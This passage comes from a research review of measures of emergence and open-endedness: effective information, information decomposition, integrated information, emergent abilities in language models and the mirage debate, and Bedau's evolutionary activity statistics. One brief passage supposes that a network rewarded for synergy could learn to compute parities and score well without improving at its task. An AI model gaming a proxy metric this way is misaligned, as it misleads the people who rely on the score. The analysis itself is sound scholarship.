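The four-state example supports him. With odds of 1/4 for every detailed state, the detailed description scores 0.41 and the coarse one 0.81, so there is a gain even when the odds match. Effectiveness is the mutual information divided by its maximum, log₂ n, where n is the number of states. Both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, so the gain comes entirely from the maximum falling from 2 bits to 1.

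Hoel's main example of a case that the old measure missed has the same structure. Eight states form two blocks of four, and the system moves at random within whichever block it starts in. The eight-state and two-block descriptions both have 1 bit of effective information, so the old measure finds no emergence. The new measure rises from 1/3 for the eight states to 1 for the two blocks. Whether the old measure missed something depends on what one wants a measure of emergence to capture. The two-block description is more efficient because it leaves out distinctions that don't matter, but it gives no more information about the future.

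In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the new measure to every possible grouping of states. Even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. They score every grouping, then compare each with all the finer descriptions that can be merged into it. A grouping contributes only if it scores higher than the best of these, and its contribution is the difference between the two scores.

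This answers part of the objection about grouping, because the analyst doesn't have to choose a grouping and most groupings perform poorly. In one six-state system, the detailed description scores 0.63. Grouping the states poorly lowers the score to 0.13, while grouping them into their natural pairs raises it to 0.84. In a five-state system with a starting state, a two-state cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 possible descriptions contribute anything. The description most people would choose, which separates start, cycle and end, contributes the most.

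Jansma and Hoel also measure how evenly the contributions spread across levels, and treat a wide spread as a sign of complexity. They applied this measure to 40-node networks grown so that new nodes were more likely to attach to well-connected ones. Complexity peaked when this bias was at about the strength that produces scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many connections.

The reformulation still requires the detailed states and their exact transition probabilities, which are rarely known outside a simulation. It also still averages within each group. *Causal Emergence 2.0* had discarded groupings that failed to preserve the system's dynamics, but Jansma and Hoel kept them because they found that the check made no significant difference, though they do not show those results.

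A search for high scores could find systems whose best-scoring description is one in which nothing happens. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel show how to build a system in which exactly one grouping out of 877 contributes anything. They use rings of states, in which the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. If there are several separate rings, the winning description scores a perfect 1. It records only which ring the system is in, and that never changes. Cisneros and colleagues had the same trouble when they used a compression score to select rules and got ones that copy every cell. A description in which nothing happens is perfectly deterministic and perfectly specific, so Jansma and Hoel's measure doesn't distinguish it from a description of something interesting.

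### Wholes that predict more than their parts

In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and their colleagues compare a whole system with its parts rather than its coarse states with its fine ones. They count a feature of the system as emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts.

The simplest example from Rosas and colleagues uses parity, which is whether the number of active parts is odd or even. Ten lights change at random at every step, except that their parity stays the same nine times in ten. Knowing the states of nine or fewer lights doesn't help predict the next state. Knowing all ten gives the parity, which reduces the uncertainty about the next parity from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits. They call this *causal decoupling*, because a property of the whole predicts itself without involving any individual part.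 If the parity instead determines whether the first light will be on, they call it *downward causation*, because the whole predicts the future of one part.

The theory behind these examples is *partial information decomposition*. It divides the information that several variables carry about a target into three kinds:

- redundant information, which more than one variable carries
- unique information, which only one carries
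- synergistic information, which is available only from several together

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system can have an emergent feature exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about its future, which is information available only from the parts taken together. Similarly, each of our eyes sees some things the other can't, and both see much of the same scene, but depth appears only with both open. An investigator can use this result to find out whether there is anything to look for before anyone has proposed a feature.

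Unfortunately, there is no single accepted formula for the three quantities, and the number of terms explodes as parts are added. For larger systems, Rosas and colleagues use a shortcut:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later),

where V is a candidate feature. If Ψ is above zero, V is emergent whichever formula one prefers. If it isn't, the result is inconclusive. When ten parts all carry the same bit about V, the formula subtracts ten bits instead of one, which can hide real synergy.

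They tried the shortcut on the Game of Life, using a 15 × 15 grid on which two small patterns collide. V recorded which types of pattern were present, wherever they were. After 1,000 steps, the types at the start gave 0.99 bits of information about the types at the end. Ψ was positive, at 0.58, so the patterns passed the test. They also simulated a flock of ten birds, with the flock's centre as V. Ψ was positive only when the birds' tendency to avoid one another was moderate. When that tendency was strong, the flock fell apart and its centre became unpredictable. When it was weak, the birds shared so much information that the test was inconclusive.

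The Game of Life and flocking results are encouraging because they match what most people would have called emergent. The parity lights fit less well, since they look like ten lights flickering at random but are the theory's purest case of causal decoupling. A search for systems with high synergy could easily end up finding parity machines.

A third test used recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain while the animal reached for objects. The team had to build V themselves, by training a program to estimate the monkey's wrist position from the recordings. Ψ was about 1.28 over 8 milliseconds. A wrist hardly moves in that time, so some of that value probably reflects the smoothness of arm movements.

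Hoel objects that mutual information depends on the data as well as on the mechanism. In a ring of gates that copy their neighbours, the mutual information rises with the variety of starting states, although the gates do the same thing every time. Rosas and colleagues accept that with observed data their measure is about prediction. They use "causal" in the economist Clive Granger's sense, in which one series causes another if the past of the first improves forecasts of the second.

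Anil Seth had already built a measure of emergence on Granger's idea in 2008. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, a large-scale variable, such as the centre of a flock, is emergent if it meets two conditions. Its own past must help to predict it even when the parts' past is already known, which is the basis of Seth's companion measure of autonomy. The parts' past must also help to predict it, so that it still depends on them. The degree to which each condition is met is measured by how much the extra data reduces the variance of the forecasting errors. Halving the variance, for example, gives a degree of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Seth multiplies the first degree by the average of the second over all the parts, so a variable that fails either condition scores zero. In a simulated flock, the score rose as he strengthened the birds' attraction to one another.

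The positions of the birds fully determine the centre of a flock, so a perfect forecast from complete data on the birds would leave nothing for the centre's own past to add. The score on the first condition would then be zero. A positive score means that the chosen forecasting method, applied to the chosen data, missed some of the information available from the birds. Such a score fits the weaker sense of emergence, in which large-scale descriptions are useful shortcuts, but a better method could make the emergence disappear.

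| Measure | What counts as emergence | What the analyst must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Effective information | A coarse description has more than the detailed one | The detailed states, the groupings allowed, and the odds of setting each state |
| Information decomposition (Rosas and colleagues) | A feature of the whole predicts something that no part does | The parts, the time interval, a candidate feature for the shortcut, and a decomposition formula for exact values |
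| Granger causality (Seth) | A large-scale variable's past improves forecasts of it, and so does the parts' past | The variables and the forecasting method |

### Integrated information

Integrated information, written Φ (phi), comes from Tononi's theory of consciousness, and effective information grew out of the same work. Φ measures how much more a system constrains its own past and future than its parts do. Roughly, one cuts the system in two in every possible way, finds the cut that makes the least difference, and measures that difference. A system made of two independent halves has a Φ of zero.

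Φ is relevant to this view because it can be higher for a coarse description of a system than for a detailed one. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a simulated creature that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others, with 97.7% accuracy. Its brain can be described in detail as a network of 72 logic gates, or coarsely as two sensors, three inner nodes and two motors, and Φ is higher for the coarse description. But the team started from the coarse network, which an evolutionary search had produced, and then built each inner node and motor out of 10 to 17 gates wired mostly in one direction. The example proves that Φ can peak at a coarse level, but it is not evidence that such peaks are common in systems that nobody designed to have them.

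The best-known objection to Φ, raised by Scott Aaronson in 2014, is that some very simple systems have an enormous Φ. One kind only applies the arithmetic of an error-correcting code, in which every output depends on many inputs. Another is a square grid of XOR gates, each of which turns on if its two inputs differ. Cutting the grid in half breaks connections all along the cut, so Φ grows with the length of the side. A large enough grid would have a higher Φ than a human brain, so by Tononi's theory it would be more conscious.

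Aaronson considered this a refutation. Tononi accepted the result and argued that such a grid would be conscious. He thought intuitions about what can be conscious were a poor reason to reject a theory that explains the evidence from brains.

They disagree about whether Φ is a proxy for consciousness or a measure of consciousness itself. If it is a proxy, the grid is a clear degenerate optimum. If consciousness simply is integrated information, a high score can never be a mistake, and no high-scoring system could count against the theory. Aaronson's position seems more reasonable for anyone who wants to use Φ as a measure, because a measure can only be checked on cases it could get wrong. On either view, the easiest way for an engineer to get a very high Φ is to build a very large grid.

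### Emergence and reward in learning agents

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (May 2026), Federico Pigozzi and Michael Levin tested whether a measure of emergence is related to success at a task. They trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. The six tasks ranged in difficulty from keeping a pendulum upright to playing Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. For each task, they combined two kinds of network, one with memory and one without, with two learning methods. They ran each combination ten times and recorded 50,400 test episodes in all.

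In each episode, they tracked the activity of a layer of 64 artificial neurons and computed an extension of the Rosas measure. This extension adds how much the whole layer's activity predicts about the future of its parts to how much it predicts about the future of the layer as a whole. To make this feasible, they split the layer in two and averaged the activity within each half, so the "parts" were two averages rather than 64 neurons.

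Their main result is a score they call reward alignment, which runs from −1 to 1:

| Task | Alignment over the whole course |
|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.99 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 1.00 |
| BipedalWalker (walking in two dimensions) | 0.86 |
| Walker2D (walking with a jointed body) | 0.35 |
| Ant (walking on four legs) | 0.49 |
| Crafter | −0.95 |

Measured from one step to the next, alignment was between 0 and 0.03 in every task.

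Pigozzi and Levin summarised how the emergence measure behaved by features such as its trend, variability and number of peaks. They compressed these features into two dimensions and found the direction in which reward increased. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one in which the features moved from start to finish. A score of 0.99 therefore means that the pattern of emergence changed in a direction associated with reward, not that emergence and reward were almost perfectly correlated. The amount of emergence might have risen, fallen or merely become steadier.

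The prediction test is easier to interpret. Pigozzi and Levin tried to predict the final reward from only the first fifth of each training run. In all six tasks, the emergence features predicted it better than the best single standard measure, such as entropy or the overall strength of the activity. Compared with all the standard measures together, they did worse in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding them to the standard measures improved the predictions in three tasks and did not worsen them in the others. So the measure probably contains some information that the standard ones lack, but not much.

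None of this shows that training a network to maximise emergence would make it a better learner. Pigozzi and Levin did not try this, and they say their results cannot establish whether emergence drives learning. Learning could just as well change the pattern of emergence as a side effect. The standard measures aligned with reward about as strongly as emergence did, so if alignment were a reason to maximise emergence, it would be a reason to maximise those measures too. In Crafter, the alignment was strongly negative, which Pigozzi and Levin suggest may reflect more time spent on early exploration.

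The networks were also trained only for reward on the task, so any link between the measure and success was found in networks that were not rewarded for raising the measure. This matters most to anyone who wants to use the measure as an objective, because the link may not hold in networks trained to raise it. A network rewarded for synergy could learn to compute parities in part of its hidden layer and score well without getting any better at walking. An experiment could test this by training some networks to raise the measure and others not, then comparing their reward on the original task. Pigozzi and Levin plan to intervene on emergence in future work.

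## The view that emergence is a sudden jump in test scores

Large language model researchers often use "emergence" in a sense that doesn't involve comparing levels of description. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Anyone with test scores for models of several sizes can apply this definition.

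"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" lists dozens of examples from published results. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

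These jumps attracted attention because the average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly and predictably as models grow. If abilities still appear suddenly, nobody can forecast the next model's abilities by extrapolating from existing models, and the next model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the model size at which an ability appears can vary. They listed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as emergent for GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters. A year later, Meta's LLaMA beat that model on the same exam with 13 billion parameters, because it was trained on more text that was better filtered.

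### The scoring-rule objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose an answer has L tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is p^L. For a ten-token answer:

| Per-token accuracy | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
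|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The middle column rises from near failure to near success while the model's per-token accuracy improves steadily. Small test sets make the rise look even more sudden. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 gets all ten tokens right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will probably score zero on a 100-question test.

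Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, because each requires only one correct choice. The model gets full credit if it assigns its highest probability to the correct option. With two options, raising that option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the mark from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smoothly changing hidden score Z becomes a pass whenever it exceeds a threshold τ. But the average over an exam jumps only if many of its questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. The objection is therefore probably stronger for arithmetic than for exams.

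Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they had four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under all-or-nothing marking, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly as models got larger. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, performance improved smoothly with size. Adding more test questions also showed that even the smallest model was above chance under all-or-nothing marking.

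*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Only four of the collection's 39 preferred metrics produced any of the jumps that other researchers had labelled as emergent, and two of them, exact match and multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice results jumped, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

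Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. An autoencoder compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, and its error shrinks smoothly as the network gets larger. When they counted only the pictures whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, a sudden "ability" to rebuild pictures appeared. They produced a similar jump in networks that recognise handwritten characters, by giving credit only when every answer in a set was correct.

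The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that scoring rules produced every jump in language models, and the experiments don't prove that they did. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that exact-match marking could hide gradual progress, but they considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on classification tasks.

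### Thresholds that survive a change of metric

One reply compares models by training loss, the average error in predicting the next token, instead of by size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved copies from throughout training on 12 benchmarks. At the same loss, models of different sizes did about equally well. Performance improved from the start on eight benchmarks. On the other four, exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

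They repeated the analysis on the two exams using continuous metrics. The probability the models gave the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but to no better than 0.75. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 1/4 also scores 0.75, since 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A Brier score can therefore improve smoothly while a model is still guessing, because the model is becoming less confident in wrong answers. This could explain some of the smoothness that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA.

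Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. Their evidence supports a threshold at which improvement starts, but it is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because performance climbs gradually from there. The threshold loss of 2.2 applies only to their data and way of splitting text into tokens, since losses from different training sets are not comparable.

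*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a cleaner counterexample, a retrieval task that a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) cannot solve with fewer than a certain number of layers. Changing the metric doesn't remove that limit, but one task isn't enough to establish how many of the reported jumps have a similar cause.

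Later studies have trained the same model several times from different random starting values. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this with small models that learn addition, and scored each by its largest loss on any single token, a continuous metric. The scores still fell into separate clusters. Whether a model acquires an ability therefore depends partly on chance, so when only one model of each size is trained, a lucky run can look like an effect of scale.

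In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sudden jumps in test scores. They used saved copies of the Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a repeated list of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

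The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens influence a prediction. Some heads had begun to attend to the previous token, and others to the token the model needed to copy. The team took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first version of the model that could do the task and imposed them on the version just before it. This recovered most of the difference in performance.

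They reproduced the effect in a one-layer transformer that had to compute each output bit from three of 16 input bits. Its loss fell in sudden steps as the network learned which inputs mattered for each output bit, one bit after another. When they nudged the network's attention towards the right inputs, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

This is strong evidence that some abilities appear abruptly for reasons unrelated to scoring. However, the jumps occur during training rather than between model sizes, and the models are far smaller than those that started the debate. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that some jumps might be real and others products of the metric, and the evidence now supports that position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

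One can also accept the arithmetic of the objection but question its importance. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute also depends on what counts as mastering a task. A jump from 11% to 90% matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, however smoothly the per-token accuracy rose. A continuous metric is more useful for predicting how the next model will perform or finding out what changed inside the current one.

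### Why a jump may not be emergence

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that emergence in complexity science requires a new and simpler description that still predicts what the system will do. Their example is fluid dynamics, which describes water by its total mass and pressure, without the position of each molecule. Nothing abrupt has to happen for that description to work, so they think suddenness is the wrong thing to look for.

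A sudden jump in test scores would not be enough to show emergence either. A program missing its final control loop fails until someone adds the loop, but few people would call the sudden improvement emergence. Krakauer and colleagues also point out that a language model's order comes from a different source than water's. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, while a language model takes in a vast amount of structured text and training adjusts each parameter individually. Test scores can't show whether the result is a compact internal model or a huge collection of separately learned responses, so Krakauer and colleagues want evidence from inside the network.

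They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- adding components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description
- the system goes through a rapid change, like a phase transition, that calls for a new description
- the system uses compressed representations internally
- it discovers a small set of building blocks for encoding regularities
- what it learns on one task helps with different ones

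Their most instructive case is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This seems to be the kind of simplification Krakauer and colleagues want, but they note that a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and that there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. They consider the evidence for emergence in language models incomplete in every case they examined.

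Their demand for internal evidence is reasonable, and it brings "emergence" closer to its meaning in the rest of science. But requiring "at least some" of five conditions is a loose test, and it doesn't specify how much simpler the new description has to be. The attention experiments of Baherwani and colleagues arguably meet it in part. "Find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" is much simpler than a list of parameters, and imposing the attention patterns changed what the model could do. Still, the effect was spread over many heads, so the simple description leaves out part of the mechanism.

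### Measuring emergence inside models and among agents

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose a stricter criterion that builds on earlier work by Rosas and colleagues. They would call a system's behaviour emergent only if its parts together carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. They argue that this criterion, unlike a jump in scores, doesn't depend on how anyone marks the answers.

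Their main example inside language models is a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who recorded the strength of each attention head's output token by token and calculated the synergy between every pair of heads. In several families of models, synergy was highest in the middle layers and redundancy was highest in the early and late ones. Networks with random parameters did not show this pattern, so it comes from training. Disabling the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the redundant ones, which suggests the measure identifies something the models use. But the measure covers only pairs, so it can miss synergy among three or more heads.

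Developers who combine several language models into one system often claim that the group is more than the sum of its parts. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each propose a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 20 too low and every agent adds 5, it becomes 30 too high, so a group whose members all react the same way keeps swinging above and below the target.

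Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- a plain version with only the rules of the game
- a version that gave every agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values
- a version that combined personas with an instruction to think about what the other agents might do

His two main measures were the Ψ shortcut of Rosas and colleagues, with the group's total error as the candidate feature, and the synergy between pairs of agents. Short recordings tend to inflate such measures, so he compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent made which guess. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

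On the Ψ test, about 3.5% of individual runs were significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance, but the combined result was highly significant. That can happen if many runs lean slightly in the same direction or a few are extreme, so the combined result is evidence about the groups as a whole but only weak evidence about any one of them. After correction for bias, typical values of Ψ were above zero in all three conditions, though the evidence was weakest where agents were told to think about others (p = 0.02).

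That instruction did clearly affect another measure, how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The value was well above zero with the instruction and close to zero in the other two conditions. But the third agent added almost nothing to what the best pair already predicted, and Riedl concludes that the coordination came mainly from agents aligning with the same feedback. He found broadly similar evidence of synergy in three other models, but the smallest model he tried, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, mostly kept swinging back and forth.

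Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl cautions that both develop alongside performance, which makes it hard to tell whether they cause it. He also used only one task, which he chose because it rewards complementary behaviour, so his results don't yet show how often such coordination arises in the work people give to groups of agents.

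## The view that open-endedness shows against a baseline without selection

Open-endedness describes a long history, so a measure of it has to follow a whole run instead of scoring one state. Counting the new types that appear during the run isn't enough, because random mutation produces new types whether or not they are useful, and a higher mutation rate can raise the count.

Riedl dealt with a similar problem by comparing groups of language models with shuffled data. The method is to estimate what would have happened anyway and subtract it, which in an evolving system means running a copy without selection. The approach goes back to Bedau and Packard's *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (1992). They wanted a way to tell whether an observed system is evolving, and their measure, *evolutionary activity*, is based on the idea that useful innovations tend to persist.

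### How the statistics work

The version that most later work builds on has four steps.

1. Choose the *components*, the things to track. They can be genes, whole genotypes or, in the fossil record, families of species.
2. Give each component a counter and add 1 for every time step in which the component exists. If it dies out, it no longer counts.
3. Make a *shadow run*, a copy of the simulation with selection switched off. Births and deaths happen at the same moments as in the main run, and the mutation rate is the same, but the program chooses at random who reproduces and who dies.
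4. Compute the activity statistics for both runs and subtract the shadow's values.

Three statistics come out of this.

- *Diversity* is the number of components present.
- *Mean activity* is the sum of the counters divided by the diversity.
- *New activity* adds up only the counters that have just reached the level where survival starts to look like more than luck, and divides that sum by the diversity.

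Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, find the threshold by comparing how often each counter value occurs in the main run and the shadow run. Low values are more common in the shadow run and high values in the main run, and the threshold is the value where the two frequency curves cross. In one simulation of five million steps, the threshold was about 210,000 steps.

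Here is a small example with three strains as the components.

| Strain | Steps in which it exists | Counter at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Blue | 1 to 4 | none, since it has died out |
| Green | 7 to 10 | 4 |

- Diversity is 2 and the counters add up to 14, so mean activity is 7.
- Suppose the shadow has three strains at step 10, with counters of 1, 2 and 3. Its mean activity is 2, and subtracting it leaves 5.
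- Suppose the window for new activity covers counters of 4 and 5. Only green falls inside it, so new activity is 4/2 = 2. The shadow has none.

By step 12, green's counter has reached 6 and left the window, so new activity falls to zero unless another strain's counter has entered the window in the meantime. But if red and green persist until step 20, mean activity rises to (20 + 14)/2 = 17. A rising mean is therefore a sign that strains are surviving, and new activity is needed to show that useful ones are still arriving.

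Bedau and colleagues used the three statistics to sort systems into classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All the shadow runs |
| 2. Bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at some settings |
| 3. Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Families in the fossil record |

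Results from Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate, show why the shadow's activity has to be subtracted. With almost no mutation, a single genotype usually occupies the whole population, so raw mean activity rises by one at every step and looks like endless success. Mean activity in the shadow rises at the same rate, so the difference is zero. With extreme mutation, no genotype lasts long enough to matter in either run. Echo never reached class 3, and it reached class 2 only when mutation rates were moderate, agents interacted often, and each agent used up a fairly large amount of resources to keep running.

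"Unbounded" here means that a statistic's highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would eventually pass any limit. The definition also concerns what happens as time goes to infinity, so no run or fossil record can show whether a statistic meets it.

### The fossil record and two simulations

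Bedau, Snyder and colleagues first reported the contrast between life and its simulations a year earlier, in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997). They applied the counters to two fossil databases, one with 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals, and to two deliberately simple simulations.

In the first, Evita, small programs copy themselves on a grid, and the only way to do better is to copy faster. In the second, Bugs, agents look for food on three-by-three blocks. Each agent inherits a table that links what it senses to a move, and agents that cycle through more of the nine squares can support a larger population. Both systems adapted early and then stopped adapting. Bugs produced at least three major innovations in the first fifth of its run, and then the population drifted among equally good genotypes.

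The shadow runs had far less activity than the real ones and much more diversity, because nothing removed the failures. This is decent evidence that the counters respond to adaptation. Judged by diversity alone, the shadow runs would have seemed more adaptive than the real ones.

In the fossil data, total activity (the sum of all the counters) and diversity both grew faster than linearly. Mean activity rose until the Permian period, which ended about 250 million years ago, and then levelled off. Neither simulation had a long-term trend in any of the statistics. Bedau and colleagues concluded that the models lacked something that the biosphere has. They suspected that organisms in nature keep creating new niches for one another, and doubted that larger simulations of the same kind would help.

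The difference is striking, but the biological half of the comparison is weaker than it looks because there was no shadow run for the fossils. Bedau and colleagues argued in 1998 that a family has to be fairly successful to leave fossils at all, so the fossil record already filters out unsuccessful families. That may be true, but the method was meant to subtract the growth that a biosphere without selection would have produced, and this filtering doesn't provide an estimate of that growth. Since the growth in total activity after the Permian came mainly from diversity, any bias in counting families also affects the result. One well-known bias is that recent rocks have more fossils to study than old ones.

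Another difficulty, which Bedau and colleagues raised themselves, is that the fossil curve resembles the early part of the Bugs curve, before that system ran out of improvements. Life on Earth could also be in a very long early phase, in which case "unbounded" would only mean that no limit has appeared yet.

### Geb and what it means to pass

The 1998 classification was also a challenge, since its designers suspected that no artificial system had class 3 dynamics. Alastair Channon took it up with Geb, a simulated world of agents controlled by neural networks. Geb has no fixed fitness function, so how well an agent does depends on the other agents. In 2001 he reported that Geb qualified as unbounded under the classification's statistics. He notes that only the fossil families had qualified before then.

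The result led to a revision of the test. Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so unlimited growth in either factor can make it grow without limit. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned growth in mean activity in a footnote, as something they had never observed. After such a case was found, Channon divided class 3 into three kinds, according to whether the growth comes from diversity, mean activity, or both.

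Growth in the mean can be misleading, as Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues explain in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), because selection can preserve what already exists as well as favour change, and the counters don't distinguish between the two. A single component that selection protects forever will keep raising the mean, while the shadow soon loses its copy. To address this, Channon used the median. If one component has a counter of 1,000 and ten others have counters of 5, the mean is about 95 but the median is 5. Dolson and colleagues call this a drastic improvement, but it fails if selection preserves just over half of the components, as it might in a stable ecosystem.

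After a shadow run has drifted for a long time, its population may have little in common with that of the main run, so a late comparison gives little information about what selection is doing at that point. A refinement called *shadow-resetting* periodically copies the state of the main run into the shadow. The baseline then shows what would have happened without selection after each reset.

Even with these repairs, the analyst must still choose which components to count. Bedau and colleagues accepted in 1998 that a system could fall into different classes at the genetic level and at the level of whole organisms. For example, a genome with 20 sites and two possible genes at each has only 40 genes to count, so new activity must stop soon after all of them have appeared. But there are 2^20 possible genotypes, over a million, so an analyst who tracks genotypes can keep finding new ones for a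 very long time.

In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish applied the test to Ecolab, a mathematical model of an evolving ecology, and the model passed through three classes as he raised the mutation rate. A system's class therefore depends on its settings as well as on the components used to describe it.

It seems fair to say that Geb passed the test, but that passing meant less than the test's designers had hoped. Dolson and colleagues, citing 1999 work by Maley, say that it is fairly easy to build a system that reaches the top class without matching anyone's idea of open-endedness. Channon co-wrote the 2019 overview by Packard and colleagues, which says that artificial life had still not matched the open-endedness of biology. The overview also describes his later work on Geb, in which the agents' maximum complexity kept growing as he enlarged the world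 and the permitted number of neurons together, but only logarithmically. Each further step in complexity therefore requires multiplying the size of the system.

### The MODES toolbox

Dolson and colleagues think sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended has mostly been unproductive. Their toolbox, MODES, measures four hallmarks of open-endedness separately, so researchers can change one setting and see which hallmarks it affects.

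It also replaces the shadow run with a *persistence filter*. A shadow run is hard to build because the programmer has to find every point at which selection acts. With the filter, the programmer labels every organism alive at some moment, lets offspring inherit the labels, and runs the system for t generations. The filter then counts only the genomes that still have living descendants.

The choice of t determines how much drift the filter lets through. In a well-mixed asexual population of N individuals without selection, the median time until everyone descends from a single member of the original population is 2N generations, though it can take much longer. Selection shortens this time a lot, so Dolson and colleagues mostly set t equal to the population size. Some drift still passes the filter, which they see mainly as an advantage because drift is part of evolution.

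A second filter strips each genome down to its *informative sites*. The program replaces one site at a time with a filler that does nothing and checks whether fitness changes. The four metrics are then:

- *Change*, the number of surviving genomes that were not among the survivors at the previous check.
- *Novelty*, the number that have never been among the survivors at any earlier check.
- *Complexity*, the largest number of informative sites in any surviving genome.
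- *Ecology*, the entropy of the surviving genotypes, which is high when many types are about equally common.

If a population alternates between two genomes, change stays at 1 while novelty drops to zero as soon as both have appeared. Activity statistics had no equivalent of the complexity metric. Counting sites is crude, but Standish's Tierra study provides some independent support for it. He computed a similar count alongside his full measure of complexity, and the full value was never more than 58% higher. The count was also far quicker to compute, taking about three hours of processor time.

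Dolson and colleagues tested the metrics on two systems they already understood well. The first was the *NK landscape*, in which organisms are strings of N bits and the effect of each bit on fitness depends on K of its neighbours. A higher K makes the landscape more rugged. They started with N = 20, K = 3 and a population of 200, then varied the settings one at a time.

In the basic version, change fell almost to zero and novelty stopped in all runs but one, as expected for a population stuck on a fitness peak. Complexity rose to 20 sites, the most the genome allows. Requiring similar organisms to share fitness gave rare types an advantage, and this was the only setting that reliably raised ecology. It also raised change but not novelty, presumably because the population was cycling through genomes it had already found. Both scores were needed to show that the population was still changing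 without producing more novelty.

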